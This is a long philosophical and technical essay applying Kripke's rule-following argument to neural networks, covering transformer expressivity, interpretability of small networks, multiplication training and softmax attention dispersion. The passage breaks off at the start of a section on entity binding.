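Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program, which can be the same in different physical machines. According to *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016), Kripke spent much of the lecture on finite automata, which can add but can't multiply. An automaton that receives two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting with the units, can add numbers of any length because it has to remember only whether there is a carry. Multiplication takes more memory as the numbers get longer, so no finite automaton gives the right product for every pair of numbers. If the brain is a finite automaton, we can't base the claim that it multiplies on its always giving the right product.

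A functionalist might say instead that the brain runs a program for a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. But the program is abstract, and every physical machine that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. Burgess illustrates the problem with an invented function, nultiplication, which gives the product when the inputs are below *N* and zero otherwise, where *N* is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. A machine that has only ever been given inputs below *N* fits both multiplication and nultiplication.

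Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program that we take it to be running, which Burgess regards as the crucial point of the lecture. If the machine somehow printed the product of two numbers above *N*, it would be working properly as a multiplier and malfunctioning as a nultiplier. The physical facts about what the machine does don't determine which of these it is. So we can't establish that it is multiplying by saying that it would give the product of any two numbers if it didn't malfunction.

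The designer's intentions settle which rule a calculator follows. A brain has no known designer whose intentions could settle this. Trained networks are in between. The people who train a network usually have a definite idea of which outputs are correct, so if they train it on sums, they can reasonably treat addition as the rule. But they rarely intend it to use a particular algorithm, so their intentions don't settle whether a wrong answer comes from a bad algorithm or from a good one that ran out of resources.

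Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that Kripke's charge of circularity fails, because the usual explanation of how a physical machine can compute a function needs only a minor addition to avoid circularity.

### Gases, glasses and larger brains

Jerry Fodor replied in 1990 that Kripke was asking for more than other sciences provide. Nobody knows what would happen if molecules were perfectly elastic and containers perfectly sealed, since that may be physically impossible, but physicists still accept the gas laws that assume these conditions. Psychologists should likewise be able to accept a law about how people would add with unlimited memory, without knowing what such people would be like.

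This is a good answer to anyone who objects to idealisation as such, but it doesn't help much in choosing between idealisations. Physicists trust the gas laws partly because real gases fit them better as conditions get closer to the ideal, and people's sums also get closer to addition when people have paper and time. But the sums get equally close to a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add. A rival gas law could likewise differ from the usual one only at pressures nobody will ever produce, and physicists would reject it as needlessly complicated.

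David Lewis thought that something similar rules out quaddition. Adding means doing the same thing when the numbers get large, while quaddition requires a change, which makes it a less natural rule to attribute to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. The first is Paul Boghossian's, who saw no obvious sense in which mathematical functions can be natural in the way physical properties are. The second is that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest theory of their past answers. This second objection matters much less when a researcher is diagnosing someone else, or a machine, because the researcher has to infer the rule from evidence.

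Simon Blackburn offered a different reply. A fragile glass would break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a person might be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers but lack the time and memory to do it. Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain that size, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't say that an ordinary person therefore has the potential to be world champion.

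Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, make a related point about treating human limits as interference, like packing that stops a glass from breaking. Packing is separate from the glass and removable, but at least some of the limits on a person's adding are relatively permanent and belong to the person. Blackburn's reply therefore works better for a computer with a slot for extra memory than for a brain or for a network whose memory depends on its own connections.

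### Building the rule from single steps

In 2020, Jared Warren tried to avoid imagining a larger brain by distinguishing three kinds of disposition, as Guardo (2021) explains in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*. Someone asked for a small sum is disposed to simply give the answer. If asked for 1,091 + 2,906, they have a complex disposition to answer 3,997 by working through the columns. If the sum is so long that they would die before finishing, they have neither of these dispositions, but they are still disposed to carry out each step of the procedure. Warren calls this a composite disposition to give the sum.

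The proposal is more powerful than it may look, because long addition has very few different steps. If the digits in a column are *a* and *b*, and the carry coming into it is *c*, then

digit to write = last digit of *a* + *b* + *c*

next carry = 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

There are ten possibilities for *a*, ten for *b* and two for *c*, so 200 steps cover every possible sum. A tester could check them all in an afternoon. To follow quaddition by the same method, a person would have to act differently depending on the size of the whole number. The mechanism doesn't allow this, because the person looks only at the current column and the carry.

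The sceptic can still ask why we should assume that the person would respond to the same digits, 3 and 4, in the same way in the ten-billionth column. But this kind of doubt arises for any disposition, including a glass's disposition to break tomorrow.

The nested-clause parser is a harder test. Its steps also look simple. It puts each noun on a stack, and when a verb arrives, it matches the verb with the top noun and removes that noun. People can do each step. For example, anyone shown "the flea" and "annoyed" can match them. On Warren's proposal, people might therefore seem to have a composite disposition to understand any depth of nesting.

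Addition passes only one carry from each step to the next, however long the numbers are, while the parser passes its whole stack, which grows with every unfinished clause. After hearing "The dog that the cat that the mouse that the flea", a listener has to remember four nouns to carry out the later steps, and most people can't. Asking what they would do next if they remembered all four means asking about a listener with more memory, which is what Warren hoped to avoid. The proposal works much better for a reader with a pencil, because the nouns stay on the page.

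It can also be unclear whether people carry out a single step correctly. English readers often accept a sentence with three nouns that each need a verb but only two verbs. Readers who have forgotten a noun may correctly perform the step "stop when no noun in memory is waiting for a verb", but the same behaviour is an error if the step is "stop when every noun in the sentence has a verb". A theorist therefore has to decide whether the step takes its input from memory or from the sentence before judging whether readers performed it correctly.

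Warren's answer to the problem of errors has met more resistance. He ties the meaning of "+" to the answers that people give in the great majority of normal situations and would give again on checking. In normal situations, nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with their thinking, which should exclude most slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who reliably gives the sum in those conditions could still mean a different function and be computing it incorrectly. Ruling this out seems to require adding that the person means addition.

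Guardo asks why normal conditions matter more than others. Someone who gives one answer when sober and another when drunk has both dispositions, so a theorist has to explain why only the sober one determines the meaning. The theorist can't say that sober answers are the right ones, because the theory is supposed to explain what makes an answer right. Neuroscientists who say the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex can support that claim with evidence from brain injuries and scans, and Guardo thinks theorists like Warren need to give an explanation of the same kind.

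Another approach describes when people are willing to say that someone is adding, instead of looking for such a fact. Kripke suggested that their test is whether the person's answers agree with their own. Boghossian (1989) pointed out that nobody would insist on agreement if they had reason to think that they themselves had become unreliable at arithmetic. It seems enough that the person has given the sum most of the time, with simple cases counting for more. This is close to how engineers decide that a machine adds, and it works well for ordinary purposes, but it doesn't distinguish an unreliable algorithm from a reliable one that runs short of memory.

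### Causes of failure outside the mechanism

Millière and Rathkopf propose using mechanisms to tell whether a language model's failure counts against its competence. It does if the cause lies in the parts and operations that explain the model's success when things go well, but not if the cause lies in other parts. They state this test only for the extra demands that a task may make, but they go on to describe three kinds of outside cause, which raises the question of whether the test could apply more generally.

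A task can demand something unrelated to the ability under test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often did better at telling "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences than when they asked the model which was better. Answering a question about grammar takes an additional skill, which a model may lack even if it handles the grammar correctly.

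The line between an ability and the limits on using it isn't always clear. Taylor Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" and found that the models did as well as people or better. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet. The models did worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a programming tool. People need to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they do. Whether the models' errors show a lack of analogical ability depends on whether counting is part of solving the analogy or a separate task, and a list of right and wrong answers can't settle that.

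Millière and Rathkopf's second kind of cause is a computational bottleneck, a limit on how much processing the model can do before it answers. They illustrate it with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can run the same group of layers many times. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence whose writer was putting glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars. After a few repetitions, it preferred "jars". With more repetitions and the same weights, it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

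The remaining kind is interference from another mechanism. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around. The network first memorised the training examples and then developed a general method. It still did badly on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers, which had interfered with the general method.

### When the same part succeeds and fails

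An overflowing adder is a problem for the test of where the cause lies. An eight-bit adder has eight small circuits, one for each column, each wired to the next. When it adds 200 and 100 and returns 44, all eight circuits work exactly as they do when it correctly adds 100 and 50. The error occurs because the last circuit produces a carry and there is no ninth circuit to receive it. The last circuit also helps explain the adder's success on smaller sums, so by this test the failure counts against the adder's competence, even though the adder would return 300 if it had a ninth circuit of the same kind.

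Huginn-0125 raises this difficulty too. The same group of layers gives the wrong answer after a few repetitions and the right answer after more. Millière and Rathkopf still count the failure as a bottleneck that hides competence. That seems right, so the location of the cause can't be the general test.

Interference poses a different problem. In Nanda's network, the memorised answers caused failures on new sums but also produced correct answers on the training examples. Whether they count among the parts that explain success therefore depends on which successes the researcher wants to explain.

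A better test for bottlenecks might be whether adding more of what the system already has would correct the error. The eight-bit adder needs one more copy of a circuit it already has, connected in the same way. Huginn-0125 needs more repetitions of the same layers. The student who drops carries needs a missing connection between columns, and adding more columns without it would not correct the error. A table of answers needs new rows, and someone has to supply their contents.

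This test assumes that we know what counts as "the same", which Kripke's sceptic questions. If an adder has eight identical columns, only a sceptic would doubt that a ninth should match them. An ordinary transformer poses a more practical problem because each layer has different weights, so nothing in the network shows what an additional layer should contain.

### Many explanations of one small network

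The test also assumes that a researcher can identify the algorithm the parts carry out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual standards for explaining a network allow only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

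XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is no room for a deviant rule that departs from it on some larger case. There is still more than one way to compute it. One algorithm works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and then checks that both results hold. Another works out whether only *A* is 1 and whether only *B* is 1, and then checks that one of these holds. The intermediate results are different:

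| *A*, *B* | At least one | Not both | Only *A* | Only *B* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that matched the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

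They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with the two algorithms above and looking for units that matched their intermediate results. The match had to survive interventions, so changing the units that supposedly held "at least one" had to change the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so their count of 45,543 overstates the number of different ways they found to compute XOR. They listed 56 distinct formulas up to three operations deep. A circuit that works on its own also may not be the one the whole network relies on, since several parts may be able to do the same job. But the result for the two algorithms is hard to dismiss, because both passed a demanding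 causal test in the same network.

The ambiguity was greater in larger networks. With five units in each hidden layer instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match, and none had only one circuit interpretation. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Researchers have also found circuits in large language models, but nobody can list all the alternatives in a model of that size.

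### What could narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller or simpler circuits did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Requiring an explanation to cover everything the network does seems more promising. The matches they accepted could leave some levels of activity without an interpretation. A stricter standard, which they take from work on causal abstraction, would require an interpretation for every internal state and a causal reason for leaving any part out.

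The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size on several logical operations at once. It fell significantly with each added task up to four. They had expected a network trained on more tasks to use a smaller part of itself for each one. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks, although these networks had only six hidden units and the effect stopped at four tasks.

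Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, suggests that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. These conditions would exclude an interpretation in which a unit merely happens to be active when *A* or *B* is 1. However, the 159 matches already met a causal standard, so conditions like these may still leave more than one algorithm.

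Yetman also gives an example of why finding the right information in a system isn't enough. Someone who carefully follows a map of Toronto while holding it upside down will get lost every time. The map is accurate and the traveller is using it, but in the wrong way, so it would be a mistake to blame a poor memory for streets.

Errors could further constrain which rule we attribute to a network. XOR is a poor test of this because a network that gets all four cases right has no errors to explain. When a task allows longer inputs, two algorithms that agree on short ones may need different amounts of memory, and so begin to fail in different places. An explanation of how a network adds would then have to show how it gets short sums right and predict which long sums it gets wrong and what it answers instead. Psychologists use errors in this way to choose between procedures that give the same correct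 answers.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a single explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone diagnosing a failure can accept two accounts of a network as long as they agree about which changes would correct it. If one account implies that the network needs to repeat the same layers once more and the other implies that it needs a missing connection, the researcher can try both changes. But when two rules differ only on inputs that no version of the network could ever process, no such experiment is possible, and the network's users have to decide which rule they want it to follow.

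## What counts as a resource limit in a neural network

Researchers can rarely test a trained network by running it unchanged on a larger machine, as they would a program, because the same learned weights encode the algorithm and determine how precisely it runs.

An attention head shows how closely a learned algorithm and its resource limits are connected. Suppose a head has to find one item among 100, and that item scores 4 while all the others score 0. The softmax gives the item a weight of only 0.36, so the head's output is mostly a mixture of the other 99. If the head's query weights were twice as large, the item would score 8 and get a weight of 0.97. The items rank in the same order either way, which suggests one algorithm running at two levels of precision, but the change in precision comes entirely from changing the weights that also encode the algorithm.

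A network can fail at a task in three ways that are easy to confuse. Its architecture may be unable to do the task with any weights. Suitable weights may exist, but training doesn't find them. Or the network may learn a method that works on inputs of the size used in training but gets worse on larger ones.

### How much one pass can do

A forward pass is a single run of a network from its input to its next token. In a transformer, each pass uses the same number of layers regardless of the text's length. Each layer processes every position at once, so a pass can do a lot of work in parallel. But a step that needs the result of another step must happen in a later layer.

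Suppose someone lines up five cups of different colours and repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to read the list of swaps and give the final order. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order, can do this for a list of any length by updating the order after every swap. A transformer that handled one swap per layer could not process a list with more swaps than it has layers.

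Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit that holds whatever method the transformer uses. They showed that circuits of simple gates can reproduce a forward pass, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. Longer inputs require more gates, but the circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output, stays the same. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Under this assumption, a forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the set of problems that these circuits can solve.

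If a standard conjecture is true, the cup problem is outside TC⁰, and no weights would let a transformer with a fixed number of layers give the final order in one pass for lists of every length.

Numerical precision is also a resource limit. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. That class doesn't include deciding whether most digits in a binary string are 1s. To decide this, an attention head would give each of *n* positions a weight of 1/*n*, which is too small for the network to represent when the input is long enough.

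These theorems concern inputs of unbounded length, so they don't show where a particular model will fail. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how depth has to grow with input length. With the cups, a network can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combine pairs of rearrangements, and repeat until one is left. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. They proved that a transformer can do this for any rule that a finite automaton can apply, if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000. These depths are guaranteed to be enough for those lengths, but a network of the same depth might handle longer strings in some other way. When they trained transformers on hard cases, though, the depth needed was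 close to what the theory predicted. Widening the network is much less efficient, since the width would have to grow faster than any power of the length.

The construction repeats one block of layers, so the same weights can handle longer inputs if they run for more rounds, just as an unchanged program can on a larger machine. An ordinary transformer can't do this because each layer has different weights.

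### Writing steps down

Chain of thought gives an ordinary transformer more steps without changing its weights. A model working on the cup problem can write the new order after each swap and start the next swap from there, so a list of 1,000 swaps becomes 1,000 easy problems.

How much written steps add to what a transformer can compute depends on their number. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which might be ten for an input of 1,000 symbols, adds little. If the number of steps is proportional to the length itself, the transformer can imitate any finite automaton. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in time that grows the same way.

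The proofs use the text as a Turing machine's tape. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the transformer writes down what the machine does at each step, including whether it moves left or right. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then. They cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can imitate any Turing machine in this way if they can write as many steps as they need.

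Chain of thought partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about adding memory to a neural network, because the model can write more text without any change to its weights. Models have a maximum text length, but real computers also have finite memory. Millière and Rathkopf point out that models trained to reason in writing do better on difficult maths and science questions when they are allowed more tokens. They conclude that failure under a small token limit is poor evidence that a model lacks competence.

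A model that has to answer 47 × 36 at once might recall or estimate the product, and use long multiplication only when it can write out the steps. Success with written steps shows that the weights can carry out a correct method, but the direct answer may never have been an attempt at that method. Writing also adds a source of failure, since a longer solution has more steps that could go wrong.

### Computation without new information

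Written steps add computation, but they also put useful information into the text. To separate these effects, researchers have given models extra computation without useful text. One way is to put filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, but the network still computes something at each of those positions, and attention heads at later positions can use the results.

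Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that a slightly idealised transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰, and nothing outside it, if the number of blank tokens can grow as any power of the input's length. Blanks therefore let the transformer do more work in parallel, but not carry out longer chains of steps. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero, it could use one blank position for each of the 1,140 sets of three. If the conjecture is right, blanks shouldn't help with long lists in the cup problem.

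Early commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than without it, although filler could replace written reasoning in experiments on certain artificial tasks. Some later models do benefit. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems when it had to answer immediately, without writing any steps, and 51% when filler such as "1 2 3" came first. Repeating the question had about the same effect. The extra tokens might have helped by making the prompt look like one that calls for a careful answer, rather than by providing room for computation. Similar gains from different kinds of filler make this less likely but don't rule it out.

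Repeating layers adds depth instead. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn-0125, the model that switched from "jars" to "glow sticks" when it had more repetitions. It has two layers at the start, a block of four that can repeat, and two at the end. With *r* repetitions its effective depth is

2 + 4*r* + 2

so 32 repetitions make it 132 layers deep, with only eight layers' worth of weights. During training, the number of repetitions varied at random around an average of about 32.

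On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the model got nothing right with one repetition. With 32, it scored 34.8% under strict marking and 42.1% under more lenient marking. The prompts included worked solutions in both cases, so the difference came from the repetitions. However, one repetition was far fewer than the model had usually had in training, and its performance suffered on almost every task. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, accuracy was 47% with one repetition, 91.5% with eight and 93.5% with 32. The zero on GSM8K may therefore reflect a general breakdown of the model more than a particular difficulty with mathematics. The continued rise in GSM8K scores after the easier tasks had levelled off is better evidence of how repetitions affect mathematics.

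The number of useful repetitions also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. On a set of difficult science questions, the model stopped improving after about 8 to 12 repetitions with no examples, but kept improving until about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra repetition takes as long as another pass through the block and uses more memory, because standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for each repetition. Geiping and colleagues found that they could overwrite the stored keys and values every four repetitions without lowering the model's score on a conversation benchmark.

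A loop is also useful only if training produces weights that use it. In an earlier attempt to train the model, the network predicted text equally well with one repetition and with 32. It had learned to ignore the state that each repetition passes to the next, so running it for longer did not help. Geiping and colleagues solved this by changing how the network rescales its internal numbers and by making smaller adjustments to the weights during training.

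### When training misses the method

Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theoretical limits on a forward pass don't explain why transformers have had so much trouble with it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads in each, to multiply two four-digit numbers. After training on 80,800 question-and-answer examples, it got less than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct.

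They then trained the same architecture on examples that at first included written working between the question and the answer. After every pass through the examples, they removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until none was left. This network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

To see what the successful network had learned, it helps to write multiplication so that each digit of the answer depends on one running total. If *a*(*i*) and *b*(*j*) are the digits of the two numbers, counting from the units as place 0, then

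total(*k*) = sum of *a*(*i*) × *b*(*j*) over all *i* + *j* = *k*, plus carry(*k* − 1)

digit(*k*) = last digit of total(*k*)

carry(*k*) = total(*k*) / 10, rounded down

For 47 × 36, the units column totals 7 × 6 = 42, so the units digit is 2 and the carry is 4. The tens column totals 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, which gives a 9 and another carry of 4. The hundreds column totals 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so the answer is 1,692. With four-digit numbers, the middle columns combine as many as four products with a carry that depends on all the earlier columns.

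A probe could read these totals much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. In the successful network, first-layer heads attended to pairs of digits and left information about their products at various positions in the text. Second-layer heads then collected the products needed for the next digit. The failed network learned the three least significant digits of the answer and the most significant one, but not the four in between. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time, the middle digits of the failed network's answers didn't respond to the earlier digits as they should have.

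They confirmed the diagnosis by adding the running total to the training objective:

loss = error in predicting the answer + λ × error in predicting the running totals

where λ sets how much the second part counts. With no written working at all, the small transformer now got 99% of the products right.

Two layers were therefore enough, and the original network failed because of how it was trained. A 12-layer network trained in the ordinary way also got about 1%, and training the small network for several times as long made no difference. Both successful methods supplied information about intermediate results. The test that separated a counter from a table adds resources without adding information about the answers, and by that test the failed network had the wrong algorithm. But a reader who knew only that a transformer and a deeper one had both failed at multiplication might easily have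 blamed the architecture.

Size may still affect what a network learns. Bai and colleagues mention a two-billion-weight model that levelled off at 95% after further training on multiplication, and they treat this as more evidence that scale doesn't help. But 95% is far above 1%, even though it falls short of their small network's 100%.

Training a model to write out its working can change both its algorithm and its resources. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to multiply by spelling out every operation. To find 5,847 × 2, the model should write that 7 × 2 is 14, put down the 4 and record a carry of 1. They report that this training significantly improves performance. The model learns a new procedure and also gains a place to keep the carry, so the improvement alone doesn't show which one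 it lacked. The two are easier to separate in Bai and colleagues' networks, because none of them wrote out any working when tested.

### Longer numbers than in training

The networks multiplied only four-digit numbers, so they were not tested on length generalisation, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. Length generalisation is a harder test and often a better guide to whether a network has a general algorithm.

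One obstacle for transformers doing addition was lining up the digits, because a digit's position in the text doesn't directly show whether it stands for tens or hundreds. In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit an extra encoding of its place within its own number. Transformers trained on sums of up to 20 digits then reached up to 99% accuracy on sums of 100 digits. During training, the count of places started at a random number, so the network also learned to use the encodings for places beyond the twentieth, which would otherwise have stayed untrained.

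The result suggests that earlier networks failed on long sums at least partly because of how they received the digits. Multiplication has been harder to extend to longer numbers. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, reviews later methods that help a transformer match digits, including one that gives the same position label to digits that belong together. These methods extended success to two or three times the training length.

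Wei also disputes the explanation given by Bai and colleagues, that training fails to connect digits that are far apart. Wei argues that the digits are far apart because the numbers are written in a line, and instead arranges the products of the binary digits in a grid. At each step, products move diagonally towards the column they belong to, and carries move to the next cell. Each cell needs information only from its neighbours, however long the numbers are.

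A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six binary digits. Repeating the step gave correct products in every test, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. The network learned to carry out long multiplication but didn't have to discover the method, because the grid started with the digits already multiplied and arranged, and the network was trained on the correct next state at each step.

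Wei trained five other networks on the same grids, including transformers, and all of them learned to predict a single step perfectly. When they had to repeat the step on larger grids, their accuracy fell to zero. Testing them only on single steps at the training size would have suggested that they knew the algorithm. According to Wei, the transformers failed because their attention weights depend on the number of cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid breaks down on a large one.

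### Attention spread over more items

The softmax makes some such effect unavoidable when scores stay within fixed bounds, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved. Let a head give scores *e*(1) to *e*(*n*) to *n* items. The weight on item *k* is

*w*(*k*) = exp(*e*(*k*)) / ( exp(*e*(1)) + … + exp(*e*(*n*)) )

If no score is above *M*, the top of this fraction is at most exp(*M*). If no score is below *m*, each of the *n* terms on the bottom is at least exp(*m*). Therefore

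*w*(*k*) ≤ exp(*M*) / ( *n* × exp(*m*) ) = exp(*M* − *m*) / *n*

As *n* grows, this ceiling falls towards zero for every item, including the one the head is supposed to find. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. Suppose the target scores 8 and everything else scores 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the target's weight is

2,981 / (2,981 + *n* − 1)

| Items | Weight on the target | Ceiling, exp(8)/*n* |
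|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 2.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.298 |

The ceiling is uninformative until it drops below 1, at about 3,000 items, but the weight has already fallen a good deal by then. The target's score would have to rise from 8 to about 12.6 to keep a weight of 0.97 among 10,000 items.

Veličković and colleagues proved that a transformer's scores have fixed bounds if its inputs come from a finite set, such as a fixed vocabulary. Each head outputs a weighted average, which can't be more extreme than the values being averaged, so adding items doesn't push later layers beyond their usual range. Position encodings that keep changing with length could break the assumption of a finite input set. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that such encodings are one way for softmax attention to imitate heads that attend only to the highest score.

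The bounds can be tight in real models. Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The difference between an attention head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.69. With that spread, a head can't give any one of 4,000 tokens a weight above 0.074. The widest spread was 14.78, which would allow a head to attend almost entirely to one token.

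A network with one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

### Picking the highest, or averaging

Suppose the head's job is to pick the item with the highest score. When it fails on a long list, we can describe it as following this rule with limited precision. The target still has the highest score among 10,000 items, as it did among 100, and the head fails only because the softmax spreads its fixed total weight too thinly. Dividing every score by a number called the temperature can correct this. With a temperature of 0.5, the target's score of 8 becomes 16, and its weight among 10,000 items rises from 0.23 to more than 0.99. This change leaves the network's weights the same and requires no information about which answers are correct.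 By the earlier test, precision is therefore a resource the head lacked.

The opposite answer is that the head computes a weighted average at every length and never picks an item. On short lists, the average happens to be close to the value of the highest-scoring item. If the target's value is 1 and all the others are 0, the head returns 0.97 for 100 items and 0.23 for 10,000, and both results are exactly what its formula gives. Training on short lists did not push the head toward any other computation. On this view, adjusting the temperature to the length of the list adds a new instruction, so the adjusted head follows a different rule.

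As with the eight-bit adder, we can describe a network as having a resource limit or as following a different rule. Theorists often assume a resource limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs that transformers can carry out particular algorithms use idealised attention heads, which attend only to the positions with the highest score and split their attention equally between ties. They acknowledge that a real head can approximate this at any fixed length, but that the approximation breaks down on longer strings.

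Both descriptions are equally useful for predicting errors, because both imply that the output drifts towards an average as the list grows. The first is more useful for correcting errors as long as the right item still has the highest score, which may often not be the case. Veličković and colleagues tried lowering the temperature automatically when a head's attention was widely spread, without retraining the network. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. A better formula for setting the temperature might have raised it further. But they warn that a temperature of zero, which removes dispersion altogether, would lower accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score and would then receive all of the head's attention.

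Researchers who sharpen a model's attention, as some have done in a memory task, need to check how the model ranks the items as well as how widely its attention spreads. Even a wrong ranking may come from limited precision rather than a wrong rule. If the items' values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the two largest differ by an average of about 0.06 in a set of 16 and 0.00006 in a set of 16,384. A network that has learned to compare values precisely enough for the small set may be unable to tell the top two apart in the large one.

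## Algorithms found inside networks and how they degrade under load

To find out whether a longer input has changed a network's algorithm or only made its execution less precise, researchers need to know what the network's internal states do. They usually write the suspected algorithm as a causal model, which lists its intermediate results and how each one affects the next. They then check whether states in the network behave like those intermediate results.

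For two-digit sums below 100, a causal model of carrying needs only one intermediate result:

carry = 1 if the units digits add up to at least 10, and 0 otherwise

tens digit of the answer = sum of the two tens digits + carry

The sum 21 + 15 = 36 has no carry, while 27 + 15 = 42 has a carry of 1. If we change the carry in 21 + 15 to 1 and leave everything else alone, the causal model gives 46. To test whether a network follows this model, a researcher runs it on both sums and copies the state that supposedly holds the carry from the 27 + 15 run into the 21 + 15 run. If the model is correct, the network's answer should change to 46. That answer is wrong for both sums, so it would mean the copied state didn't simply contain an answer. Researchers call this use of activation patching an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer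 matches the causal model's.

The network rarely gives the predicted answer after every swap. Suppose it does so after 80% of them. It may use the carry every time, but the state that holds the carry may sometimes be too weak to change the answer. Or it may answer some sums another way, such as from memory, so the carry doesn't affect them. The swap may also have copied only part of the state that holds the carry. The answers in the other 20% of cases are better evidence than the score, especially if the researcher chooses inputs for which each candidate algorithm predicts a different answer. Even full agreement may not identify a single algorithm, as the experiments with XOR showed.

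### Retrieving one pair from a list

A language model given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to connect each person with the right food to answer "Who loves pie?" Researchers call this entity binding. Studies of lists with two or three pairs found that models retrieve the answer by position. The model identifies "pie" as being in the second clause, then retrieves the name from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this idea on lists of up to 20 clauses, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

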